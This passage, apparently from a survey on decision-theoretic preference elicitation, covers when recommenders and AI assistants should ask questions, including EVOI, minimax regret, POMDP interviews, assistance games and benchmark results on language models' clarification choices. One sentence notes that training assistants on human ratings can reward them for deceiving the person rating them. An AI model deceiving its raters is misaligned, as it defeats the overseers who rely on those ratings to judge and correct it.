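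Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the Power of Conversations*, were disappointed that this limit was not much smaller. They also objected to asking on a fixed schedule, because the system then interrupts listeners whose tastes it has already learned and may not ask when its estimates are uncertain. One of their algorithms, CLiME, decides when to ask as follows.

1. Keep a record of how much evidence there is about each direction of taste, meaning each independent combination of item features.
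2. From time to time, look for directions with too little evidence.
3. For each of these, ask about the key term that lies closest to it.
4. Recommend the item with the highest plausible value, as UCB does.

The evidence required increases with the number of rounds, so the agent keeps asking about any direction that the user's reactions to items don't cover. A second algorithm, CLiSK, keeps the fixed schedule but adds small random changes to the key terms. For example, it might ask about dark comedy instead of comedy, which reveals finer differences in taste.

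With d features and T rounds, CLiME's regret is at most on the order of √(d · T · log T), compared with an earlier limit of d · √T · log T for ConUCB. With 50 features, the new limit is about seven times smaller, and the smaller logarithmic factor reduces it further. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than the order of √(d · T) in general. In tests on artificial and real data, the new algorithms had at least 14.6% less cumulative regret than earlier ones.

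These figures count regret only from the recommended items, not from questions, however much they annoy the user. A service that interrupts constantly can therefore score better than one that asks rarely and recommends almost as well. A fairer comparison would add a penalty for each question, measured in the same units as the penalty for recommending a poor song. The more recent *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) lets users answer more freely, by stating broad priorities in their own words. Its method combines these statements with users' reactions to its recommendations.

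## Planning more than one question ahead

Most of the methods so far choose each question as if it were the last. This can fail badly when an answer is useful only in combination with another.

### Two questions that only help together

Suppose a user has two independent unknown traits, each equally likely to be a yes or a no. The agent can recommend one of three items. The "match" item is worth 1 to her if her traits are the same and 0 if they differ. The "differ" item is worth 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The safe item is worth 0.6 to everyone.

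| Traits the agent knows | Match item | Differ item | Safe item | Best expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Either question alone has an EVOI of zero, but the two together have an EVOI of 0.4. An agent that uses one-step EVOI therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe item, even if asking takes almost no effort. Information gain doesn't take the decision into account, but an agent that maximises it gets one bit from each question, so it asks both and finds the right item.

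Choosing the first question for its information about which item is best would not help, because the match and differ items are equally likely to be best both before and after the answer. The example also doesn't depend on exact symmetry, since both EVOIs stay at zero as long as the probability of each "yes" is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The agent would avoid the problem if it could show her the match and differ items and let her pick, since that single question has an EVOI of 0.4. More generally, suppose the user chooses between items without mistakes and the agent can show any pair. If the current recommendation is not the best item for every possible user, some other item is better for at least some of them. Showing both items helps those users and harms nobody, so the pair has a positive EVOI. If there is no penalty for asking such questions, a one-step agent never stops too early.

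An agent that plans only one question ahead can stop too early if the user makes mistakes. In the five-item example with logistic errors and γ = 0.4, no single answer is reliable enough to change the recommendation from x2, so every pair has an EVOI of zero. But if the agent asks the user to compare x3 and x4 twice and she chooses x3 both times, it should switch to x1. The two questions together are worth about 0.006.

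### Increasing returns

Economists often assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information can break this pattern. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains their finding that the marginal value of a very small amount of information is zero. Since free information never has negative value, information that is useful at all must have increasing returns over some range.

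*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) gives the intuition that a weak signal hardly changes what the agent believes, so it doesn't change what the agent does unless the agent was already indifferent.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two items. Its belief about the first item's advantage is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. It can ask the user to rate the difference, but each rating has a random error with standard deviation 5. The earlier formula for the EVOI of a normal belief gives these values.

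| Ratings | EVOI of all of them together | EVOI per rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.0038 |
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.0050 |
| 16 | 0.075 | 0.0047 |
| 32 | 0.113 | 0.0035 |

If each rating carries a penalty of 0.003, a one-step agent asks for none, although 16 ratings would be worth 0.075 and carry a total penalty of only 0.048. If the two items started out tied, the first rating would be worth 0.078 and each later one would add less.

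Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, point out that Radner and Stiglitz's theorem assumes finite numbers of states and signals, so it doesn't apply to most studies of how much information to acquire. They give conditions for the same result in a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the information, not on the decision maker's preferences.

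The result also depends on how the amount of information is measured. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that one natural measure always gives diminishing or constant returns, while another almost never does. In the two-trait example, suppose a signal reveals both traits with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. It is worth 0.4p, so doubling p doubles its value. But an agent that asks real questions usually can't get information in this form.

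Increasing returns affect how an agent should divide its questions among items. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, found that when many items look identical, it is often better to ignore some completely than to test them all equally. Suppose there are 20 items whose utilities are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent can collect 20 ratings, again with errors of standard deviation 5. Rating every item once gives a recommendation with an average utility of 0.37. Rating ten items twice raises this to 0.42, and rating five items four times raises it to 0.43, even though the agent learns nothing about the other 15.

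Choosing one question at a time is safer when returns do diminish. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) proves a performance guarantee for a one-step rule under that assumption.

### Why worst-case utility often makes questions look worthless

An agent without probabilities may choose the item with the highest worst-case utility, a rule called maximin. In the five-item example, this is x1, which gives every user at least 0.35. If the agent asks a user to compare x1 with x2, it can guarantee her 0.526 after either answer by recommending the item she picks.

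No further question can improve that guarantee, because a user with w = 0.466 could have given either answer and gets at most 0.526 from any item. More questions would still help other users. If a user picked x2, for example, x4 would be better for her over 62% of the remaining range, but a maximin agent has no reason to ask.

Sometimes even the first question doesn't improve the worst case. Suppose the items were coffees that the agent could blend. A mixture of 68% x1 and 32% x2 would score 0.526 on both features, so it would be worth 0.526 to every user before the agent asked anything. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that if the agent can recommend any blend of the available options, no set of questions, however long, raises the worst-case utility. The proof resembles von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

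Viappiani and Boutilier note that with a finite catalogue, often no single choice question improves the worst case, so a one-step agent has to break ties by some other rule. Several questions together may still improve it. In the two-trait example, either question alone leaves the guaranteed utility at 0.6, but asking both raises it to 1. A one-step agent calculates a value of zero for each question both here and in the coffee blend example, where further questions are useless, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

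Minimax regret is less prone to this problem because it compares each item with what the user could have had. After she picks x2 over x1, recommending x4 has a maximum regret of 0.06, and asking her to compare x2 with x4 reduces that regret to zero.

### The whole interview as one problem

The direct solution is to value each question by everything the agent could do after the answer, including asking more questions. Boutilier did this by treating the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for planning when the true state of the world is hidden.

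- **State:** the user's utility function, which the agent can't see and which doesn't change.
- **Actions:** asking a question, or making a recommendation, which ends the interview.
- **Observations:** her answers, with probabilities given by the response model.
- **Rewards:** minus the cost c(q) for each question, and the user's utility for the final recommendation.

The agent plans from its belief P, which it updates by Bayes' rule. The value of a belief is

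V(P) = max { EU*(P), max over q of [ −c(q) + δ Σ P(r) V(P_r) ] },

where δ is a discount factor of at most 1. The first term is the value of recommending now. The second is the value of asking the best question and continuing optimally. One-step EVOI replaces V(P_r) on the right with EU*(P_r), as if the agent had to recommend right after the answer.

In the two-trait example, suppose each question reduces the payoff by c, and set δ = 1. Once the agent knows one trait, asking about the other gives a payoff of 1 − c. So before it knows either, asking about both gives 1 − 2c, which is better than recommending the safe item if c is below 0.2.

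Boutilier gives a larger example with seven outcomes. The first six can be pictured in a circle. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four, with utilities between 0 and 0.1. The agent doesn't know which of the six neighbouring pairs she loves. Each pair has a decision that leads to either of its outcomes with equal probability. A seventh decision leads to a safe outcome worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

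The right decision is worth 0.95 on average, and the safe one is worth 0.75. One question can at best narrow the possible pairs to two. The best risky decision is then worth (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 0.725, slightly less than the safe one, so an agent that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. If she answers without mistakes, a good plan identifies her pair in two or three questions, or 2.67 on average. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, which leaves about 0.90. In the two interviews he shows, his program asked two and three questions and reached the right decision.

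Most realistic problems can't be solved exactly. Utilities are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible states, while standard POMDP methods rely on a finite number. The questions are continuous too, because the agent can choose any probability for a standard gamble. Beliefs also become more complicated with each answer. If the agent starts with a single bell curve and allows for mistaken answers, each answer can split every piece of the belief in two, giving up to 1,024 pieces after ten questions.

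Boutilier's program instead learned an approximate value for each type of question before meeting any user. With four outcomes and six decisions, the learning took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, and the average error was about 2.5%. Choosing a question during an interview then took hundredths of a second.

However, the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, which Boutilier attributed to the crude approximation. Another likely cause is a mistake in the method. When a belief is a mixture of several simpler beliefs, the program averages the question's values under each of them. This would be correct if the agent's later actions were fixed, but the agent chooses them according to what it knows. In the two-trait example, an agent can get 1 if it knows that the traits match or knows that they differ. If it doesn't know which is true, it gets only 0.6 without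 asking, but averaging the two values gives 1. The averaging rule therefore overvalues questions that leave the important uncertainty unresolved.

### Looking a little further ahead

A simpler approach is to plan a fixed number of questions ahead and assume that the agent makes its recommendation after the last one. The computation required rises steeply with the number of questions. For the 187 student rentals, there are 17,391 pairs to ask about, each with two possible answers, so there are 34,782 cases for one question, 1.2 billion for two and 42 trillion for three.

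When the user can choose between any two items, the benefit of planning ahead may be small. In the five-item example with noiseless answers, a two-question interview leads to a recommendation worth 0.684 on average if it starts with x1 and x2, and 0.683 if it starts with x1 and x4, the best single question.

The benefit is much larger when questions are useful only in combination. Suppose the user in the two-trait example has ten traits, only two of which determine the best item, and each question costs 0.02. The agent breaks ties at random and stops once it knows which item is best. The table includes a mixed rule that follows EVOI when some question has positive EVOI, and information gain otherwise.

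| Rule | Average number of questions | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step EVOI | 0 | 0.60 |
| Information gain | 7.33 | 0.85 |
| Mixed rule | 4.67 | 0.91 |
| Planning two questions ahead | 2 | 0.96 |

Information gain is the same for relevant and irrelevant traits, since every answer yields one bit. The mixed rule also starts at random, but after a question about one relevant trait, the other has an EVOI of 0.4, so the rule selects it next. Hyperedge Cutting, the earlier method that cuts links between decision regions, also needs 4.67 questions here. Planning two questions ahead finds the right pair immediately, but would fail if the best item depended on three traits in the same way.

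The mixed rule needs a limit on how long it keeps asking when no question has a positive EVOI. Without one, it would ask about all ten traits even if none of them affected the decision. Choosing questions by information gain would have the same problem, even though it guarantees optimal long-run learning under the conditions described earlier.

### Choosing several questions together

An agent can also choose a whole set of questions in advance. This is necessary for a paper questionnaire, or for a study in which everyone must answer the same questions. Vayanos and colleagues look for the K comparisons that lead to the best guaranteed recommendation:

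max over questions, min over answers, max over items, min over w of u(x; w),

where the last minimum covers every w consistent with the answers. They also solve a version for minimax regret. To allow for mistakes, they let answers contradict the utility function slightly, up to a total amount for the whole questionnaire. A user can then misjudge two close items but not two very different ones.

Even scoring a given set of questions is NP-hard, including when there are only two items to recommend. Because the number of possible answer patterns doubles with each question, Vayanos and colleagues start with only a few patterns.

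1. Find the best questions for the answer patterns on the current list.
2. Find the pattern that leads to the worst result for those questions.
3. If the result is worse than step 1 assumed, add the pattern to the list and repeat.
4. Otherwise, stop.

They used artificial data to compare this with asking random questions. They also tested an agent that chose questions one at a time, using the same worst-case criterion and looking only one step ahead. In the table, 0 is the guaranteed utility without questions and 1 is the guaranteed utility with full knowledge of the user.

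| Questions | Chosen together in advance | Random, in advance | Chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

When the questions were chosen in advance, the second added nothing on average and the third added 0.04. Choosing each question after seeing the previous answer worked better, so adapting seems to matter more than planning the questions jointly. The comparison somewhat favours the adaptive agent, because its figures are the worst results among 50 simulated users, while the figures for questions chosen in advance hold for any possible answers.

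Vayanos and colleagues also tested two established methods that choose each question to shrink the set of possible utility functions the most. Shrinking the set quickly did little to improve the worst case. After ten questions, the two methods' guarantees were only 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.54 for random questions chosen one at a time.

The intended application was housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people are homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available in the previous year. Officials have to choose a policy for allocating the units, and they may disagree about how to weigh effectiveness against fairness. Black residents, for example, return to homelessness at almost twice the rate of white residents. Officials would find it hard to put numbers on such trade-offs, but they can compare two policies.

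The researchers used records of 22,165 people from 16 US communities to estimate how 25 possible policies would perform on 17 attributes. One attribute was the number of people still housed after a year, two measured how easy the policy was to understand, and 14 concerned fairness by race, age and gender. There are 300 possible comparisons between pairs of policies, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten of those comparisons.

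With the minimax regret version, one well-chosen question did better than ten random ones did on average. When the agent chose questions one at a time, seven were enough to find the best policy for every simulated official who answered consistently. When the officials answered inconsistently, the recommended policy was always among the official's top six. These results show that the method can handle a problem of realistic size, but no real officials took part. The estimates of how each policy would perform also assume that the records include everything that influenced both who got housing and how they fared.

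### When the best next question falls behind

Simulations by Viappiani and Boutilier show that choosing the best next question each time can lose its advantage over a longer interview. In each round, one agent showed the pair of items with the lowest setwise maximum regret, which is also the best next question by worst-case regret. Another agent used query iteration, which repeatedly replaces each item in a question with the recommendation that would follow if the user chose it.

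| Catalogue | Result for the one-step optimal pairs |
|---|---|
| 81 artificial items | Did well for about 20 questions, then fell behind query iteration |
| Configurable products with 15 yes-or-no features | Led for 30 questions, then query iteration caught up and overtook them |
| 187 student rentals | Query iteration never overtook them |

For the configurable products, a simpler method also overtook the optimal pairs. It asks about the current recommendation and the item that would cause the most regret if the agent were wrong.

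Viappiani and Boutilier suspect that ties caused the problem with the 81 items. This catalogue contained every combination of four features, so many pairs probably had the same worst-case score. Query iteration optimises the recommendation after each answer separately, so it may also improve the result after the less damaging answer.

The five-item example shows how ties in the worst-case score hide such differences. Comparing x1 with x2, x1 with x4, or x3 with x5 leaves a maximum regret of 0.07 after the worse answer. After the other answer, the maximum regret is 0.060, 0.047 or 0.058 respectively, so comparing x1 with x4 is the best choice. An agent could break ties by looking at the second-worst answer, which takes little extra computation because it has already calculated the regret after each one.

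Query iteration is still faster than the exact method under minimax regret, taking 1.9 seconds to find a pair of rentals compared with 37.5 seconds. For a long interview, a quick approximation may therefore be the better choice even when the agent has time to find the best next question.

### Planning questions and actions together

In all these models, the agent finishes asking before it does anything for the user. But it could often start helping before it has the answers. Suppose the earlier dinner guest has no allergies but won't answer her phone for another 20 minutes. Dinner takes 30 minutes to cook, and the first 20 are the same for Thai and Italian food. Each minute beyond 30 lowers utility by 0.01.

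The agent does best if it does the shared preparation first and then asks her which cuisine she wants. It finishes on time with the right cuisine, for a value of 1.00. If it cooks one cuisine without asking, dinner is worth 0.95 on average. If it waits for her answer before starting, dinner takes 50 minutes and is worth 0.80, so an agent that compared only these last two options would not ask.

Assistance games cover this kind of planning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) and Shah and colleagues (2020). A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the human knows it. The assistant can ask a question, do something useful or wait, and it compares all three by expected reward. Boutilier's model is the special case in which the human only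 answers questions and the assistant only asks them and makes a final recommendation.

An assistant can ask a question without using words. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained an assistant to collect objects for a partner who knew which ones to take. The assistant learned to ask by moving into its partner's field of view, and the partner answered by stepping closer if the assistant should collect the object. In a separate experiment, ten people each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without one. They scored 4.2 on average with it and 3.8 alone.

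The human can plan too. In a POMDP, the model of how she responds is fixed, but in an assistance game she may choose her answer for its effect on the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what her action reveals depends on her whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

The earlier user with w = 0.5 picked x5 over x3 and got x4, although she would have preferred x1. If she had known how the agent would respond, she could have said x3 and got x1. If she and the agent both treat her answers as requests for particular items, even the weakest question, x1 against x3, could be worth 0.674 instead of 0.622, because its two answers could stand for x1 and x4. But an agent that takes "x3" literally will wrongly conclude that w is below 0.474, and may choose its next question on that basis.

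Solving assistance games is harder than planning an interview, because the assistant needs both a good model of how people behave and a plan that allows for its uncertainty. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible goals, while their environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. They propose assistance games as an alternative to training AI assistants on human ratings, which can reward an assistant for deceiving the person who rates it.

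In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many interactions. The researchers measure assistance regret, the gap between the total utility the pair achieves and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have achieved. This gap includes losses from the human's poor communication as well as the assistant's poor choices. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, in which the human's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. They also prove fundamental limits on learning when preferences do change in response to the assistant.

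## Deciding when to stop asking and what to recommend

An agent that chooses one question at a time needs a separate rule for when to stop, unlike one that plans the whole interview, including its end. It can stop when no question would improve its recommendation enough to justify asking it, when its recommendation can't be much worse than the best option, or when the user wants to stop. Whichever rule it follows, it will usually have to recommend something while still unsure what she wants.

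### What each stopping rule guarantees

In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin suggest that a film recommender stop asking a user to rate films when the delay and mental effort of another question outweigh its EVOI. The delay and effort have to be measured in the same units as the utility of the recommendation.

If a question's EVOI exceeds the utility lost by asking it, asking it and then stopping is better on average than stopping now. An agent with an accurate belief that asks only such questions therefore never asks too much. It can stop too early, though, when questions are useful only together, as in the two-trait example. No series of questions can add more than D(P), the expected regret of recommending now, so the agent can safely stop once D(P) is below the utility lost by asking a single question. In the two-trait example D(P) is 0.4, so if asking a question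 loses 0.02, the agent should consider several questions together before it stops.

The rule does not guarantee a good recommendation for any individual user. She may be one of the few for whom the recommendation is poor, but the agent stops asking anyway because finding out would take too many questions on average.

**One rule is to stop when the maximum regret falls below a tolerance.** With a tolerance of 0.05, every user loses at most 0.05, whatever her utilities are, and the agent needs no probabilities to guarantee this. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that minimax regret can never rise as answers come in, because each answer only shrinks the set of possible utility functions. But the guarantee holds only if the answers are accurate. One mistake can rule out a user's true utilities, and the maximum regret may then fall to zero for the wrong item. The rule also doesn't account for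 the burden of asking, so an agent may ask many questions to rule out utilities that very few users have.

**The user can decide when to stop.** She knows how tired she is and how much she likes what is on the screen, which the agent can't observe. But she doesn't know what else is in the catalogue, so she may stop one question before the agent would have found something much better, or keep answering when nothing better exists. The agent can help by showing its estimate of how much another answer would improve the result.

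### How the cost of a question moves the stopping point

In the five-item example with the uniform belief and noiseless answers, an agent that always asks the question with the highest EVOI first asks the user to choose between x1 and x4. That question has an EVOI of 0.124. If she chooses x1, the best second question compares x1 with x3 and has an EVOI of 0.0114. If she chooses x4, it compares x2 with x4 and has an EVOI of 0.0074. A third question is useful only if she has chosen x1 twice. It compares x1 with x2 and has an EVOI of 0.0031.

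| Cost per question | Average number of questions | Average utility of the recommendation | Average utility after costs | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 1.51 | 0.680 | 0.665 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 0.683 | 0.673 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 2.34 | 0.684 | 0.682 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per question, the agent asks again only if the user's first answer was x1. A fixed number of questions would be too many for some users and too few for others.

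The agent asks exactly one question at any cost between 0.0114 and 0.124, so a designer who misjudges the cost by a factor of five may lose nothing. This tolerance is useful because nobody knows how to measure the cost well. Dong and colleagues give every question the same cost and call modelling real mental effort an open research problem. If each question is more tiring than the last, the agent should compare each question's EVOI with the current cost, and will stop sooner.

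Boutilier and colleagues tested their questions, though not their stopping rule, on 5,831 people's ratings of 1,003 films. They hid some of a test user's ratings, revealed one as the answer to a question, and measured how far the recommended film fell short of her favourite among the rest. Choosing the question by EVOI reduced this loss much more than choosing at random, especially when the system knew only a few of her ratings. Asking about the films that other people's ratings differed on most worked no better than asking at random. The system asked every test user a question, even though the highest EVOI was negligible for many of them. The researchers expected a considerably larger improvement per question if the system asked only when the EVOI exceeded a threshold.

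### Being right before being able to prove it

An agent often finds the best item well before it can rule out all the others. In the five-item example, a user with w = 0.3 says she prefers x1 to x4, and the agent recommends x1. This is her best item, so her true regret is zero after one question. But her answer is also consistent with w = 0, in which case x3 would be better by 0.07. The agent needs two more answers, x1 over x3 and x1 over x2, to bring the maximum regret down to zero. After one question, the agent has the right item for 63% of users, but it can't yet prove this for any of them.

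Viappiani and Boutilier measured this gap with the 187 student rentals. They simulated 50 users with randomly drawn utilities and showed each a series of shortlists, which the agent chose by minimax regret. They recorded both the maximum regret, which the agent can calculate, and the true regret, which only the experimenters could see.

| Flats per shortlist | Questions until true regret is zero | Questions until maximum regret is zero |
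|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 25 | about 35 |
| 5 | about 10 | about 20 |

With either list length, the agent asked about ten questions to prove that its recommendation was right. With lists of five, that was half the interview. An agent that requires proof asks those questions without improving the average result.

The longer lists reduced the number of questions, but not necessarily the user's effort. To reach a proof, a user had to look at about 105 flats (counting repeats) in lists of three, or 100 in lists of five. To reach the right flat, she had to look at about 75 in lists of three, or 50 in lists of five. The case for longer lists is therefore stronger if the agent can stop without a proof. A fair penalty per question should also rise with the length of the list.

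A tolerance above zero avoids some of the extra questions. A Bayesian agent can also estimate the true regret with D(P), the average regret under its current belief. After the first answer in the five-item example, the expected regret is about 0.01, while the maximum regret is 0.05 or 0.07. An agent that trusts its belief can stop there, as the prenatal testing program did when its expected loss fell below a threshold. An agent without a trustworthy belief can't tell whether more questions would improve the recommendation or only confirm it.

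### What to recommend when doubt remains

The agent can now offer the item with the highest expected utility, the item with the smallest maximum regret, or a shortlist.

As the choice between x2 and x5 showed, **expected utility** suits an agent whose probabilities are sound, but **minimax regret** is more suitable when they are guesses.

The two rules can lead to different recommendations for the dinner guest. Suppose again that 1% of guests are allergic to nuts, but the agent can't ask. A dish with nuts has an expected utility of 0.85 and a nut-free dish has 0.75, so an agent using the expected-utility rule recommends the dish with nuts. The largest possible regret for that dish is 9.9, which occurs if she is allergic and prefers the other cuisine. For the nut-free dish it is 0.3, made up of 0.2 for leaving out the nuts and 0.1 for the wrong cuisine, so an agent using minimax regret recommends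 the nut-free dish. The expected-utility rule would lead to the same recommendation if the probability of an allergy were above 2%. An agent that can't tell 1% from 3% therefore has little reason to risk the nuts for a gain of 0.1 in expected utility.

**A shortlist** lets the user resolve the remaining doubt about which item is best by looking at the options. The next table shows what the agent could offer in the five-item example after one answer.

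| Her answer | Offer | Expected utility | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 over x4 | x1 | 0.596 | 0.07 |
| x1 over x4 | x1 and x3 | 0.607 | 0.05 |
| x1 over x4 | x1, x2 and x3 | 0.609 | 0 |
| x4 over x1 | x4 | 0.756 | 0.05 |
| x4 over x1 | x2 and x4 | 0.763 | 0 |

If the agent offers a list with one item for each decision region that is still possible, and the user chooses from it without error, there is no regret, even if the agent doesn't know which region she is in. The list is in effect one more question, whose answer she acts on herself, so reading it takes effort too. For a user who has said x4, adding x2 to the offer is worth 0.007. If the effort of comparing two laptops outweighs that gain, the agent should recommend only x4.

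Viappiani and Boutilier compared lists of different lengths after each simulated user had answered five questions. The largest possible regret fell as the lists grew, and it fell faster when the agent chose the items as a set. But a shortlist doesn't help when the agent has to act by itself, or when the user can't judge the items by looking at them. The agent then has to choose one item, so asking first is more valuable.

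### When an assistant should ask

Language-model assistants face the same choice whenever a request is incomplete. Someone who asks an assistant to book a flight to London may not mention a budget, a departure time or whether she minds changing planes. Many assistants ask questions until their confidence passes a threshold. This rule can be right if the threshold is set correctly.

*CAPTURE* derives the correct threshold for a choice between two options. *CAPTURE* (2026) is about assistants that remember users' preferences and have to decide whether to accept or reject an apparent change. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a question costs κ, and the user's answer is wrong with probability ε, whichever option is right. Let e be the probability that the assistant's own best guess is wrong. Acting now loses e on average, and asking and then following the answer loses κ + ε. The assistant should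 therefore ask only if

e > κ + ε.

This is the same as the EVOI rule, because an answer that reduces the error rate from e to ε is worth e − ε. If κ is 0.05 and ε is 0.10, the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 85%. If a wrong decision causes a loss of 10 instead of 1, the condition becomes e > κ/10 + ε, and the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 89.5%. So a confidence threshold works for choices between two options as long as it changes with the stakes, κ and the reliability of the answers. The theorem assumes one error rate for every situation, and *CAPTURE* doesn't present the theorem as evidence of how accurate real answers are.

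In the guessing games that Dong and colleagues used, the best of the simpler stopping rules changed with the cost of a question. They tried several settings of each rule at each cost. When a question cost 0.01 or 0.02, the best rule was to ask until the model was 90% confident. At 0.05 it was to ask five questions every time, at 0.10 to stop at 50% confidence, and at 0.20 to ask nothing. The EVOI rule needed no such tuning and beat the best alternative at the three lowest costs, for example by 7.72 to 6.88 at 0.02. It lost at 0.10, by 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20. Overestimating the value of a question does more damage when questions cost more.

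### Recognising that an answer would change nothing

Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one member hasn't said which of two she prefers. If the same apartment is best for the group either way, there is no reason to ask her. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models notice this. Under their rule, a model should:

- act if some action is acceptable under every preference the users might have;
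- ask if there is an acceptable action for each possible preference, but no single action that suits them all;
- propose a change to the requirements if no action satisfies them, as when every apartment is over budget. No question about preferences can help then.

The rule stops asking once the decision is settled, even if uncertainty remains. Where "acceptable" means "best", this means asking until the maximum regret is zero, so the rule ignores how much is at stake and how much effort a question takes. In the five-item example, if w were known to lie between 0.45 and 0.48, the rule would still require a question, even though recommending x1 could lose at most 0.014.

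Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. They paired tasks that looked alike, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. A program computed the right decision for each task.

OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks where it should simply have acted. It erred in 14% of the tasks that called for action and in under 1% of the others. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks that called for action. Both models were good at detecting missing information but much worse at recognizing when it didn't matter.

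The instructions made a surprising difference. In a subset of 2,160 tasks, Li and colleagues also specified exactly what an answer should contain. In a further version, they asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Instructions | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-5-Sonnet | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Exact contents specified | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
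| Evidence required as well | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

The evidence is essentially the calculation that the rule requires, so the models probably did poorly at first partly because they hadn't worked through the cases. Once the instructions were explicit, reminding the models that they could ask or propose changes had little effect.

Li and colleagues also scored the full answers, including the action or question itself. GPT-6-Astra got 50.8% of these right under the original instructions and 94.4% once the instructions specified what an answer should contain. Unclear instructions account for much of the difference. In the main test, for instance, the model recognised all 720 impossible requests, but every answer failed because it left out a field that the original instructions hadn't clearly asked for.

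These puzzles had exact solutions and no penalty for asking questions. Real assistants have to judge from a conversation which preferences are possible, which is harder than checking a given list.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

An assistant can also learn by acting, if the user can correct it. Suppose its best guess is right with probability p, and either a question or a correction would settle what she wants. A question lowers her utility by c, and a correction lowers it by k. Asking first always loses c, while acting first loses (1 − p)k on average, because she only has to correct wrong guesses. If the guess is right 80% of the time and k is 0.10, acting first loses 0.02 on average, so a question with c = 0.03 isn't worth asking. If the action can't be undone and a mistake lowers her utility by 1, acting first loses 0.20 on average and the assistant should ask.

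*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison before each turn.

1. A language model suggests five things the user might mean, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. The model drafts several questions and simulates the user's answers.
3. For each answer, the assistant updates the weights and estimates how good its best response would then be.
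4. If the user can correct it, the assistant also simulates acting now and receiving a correction.
5. It asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs.

The rule uses decision value to determine when to stop asking. The researchers compared it with versions that used information gain or an entropy threshold, on a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, those versions gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the researchers let users correct wrong answers in a test with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the value-based assistant asked fewer questions than before and its total of questions and corrections also fell, while both numbers rose for every other method.

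Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason did not produce the same behaviour. At higher reasoning settings it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra effort to compose an answer rather than check whether it had understood the request.

In another test, the new assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about six points worse than the new one. That gap probably comes from the examples of other users' preferences that the new assistant had seen, since better stopping can't explain it. Without the examples, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, with an eleventh of the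 questions. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, so the assistant skipped questions because their expected effect was close to zero.

The assistant looks only one question ahead, and in the kitchen it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. All the users were simulated, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the answers, which makes the test more realistic than if the assistant had known exactly how users would respond.

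### Recommenders that stop on uncertainty

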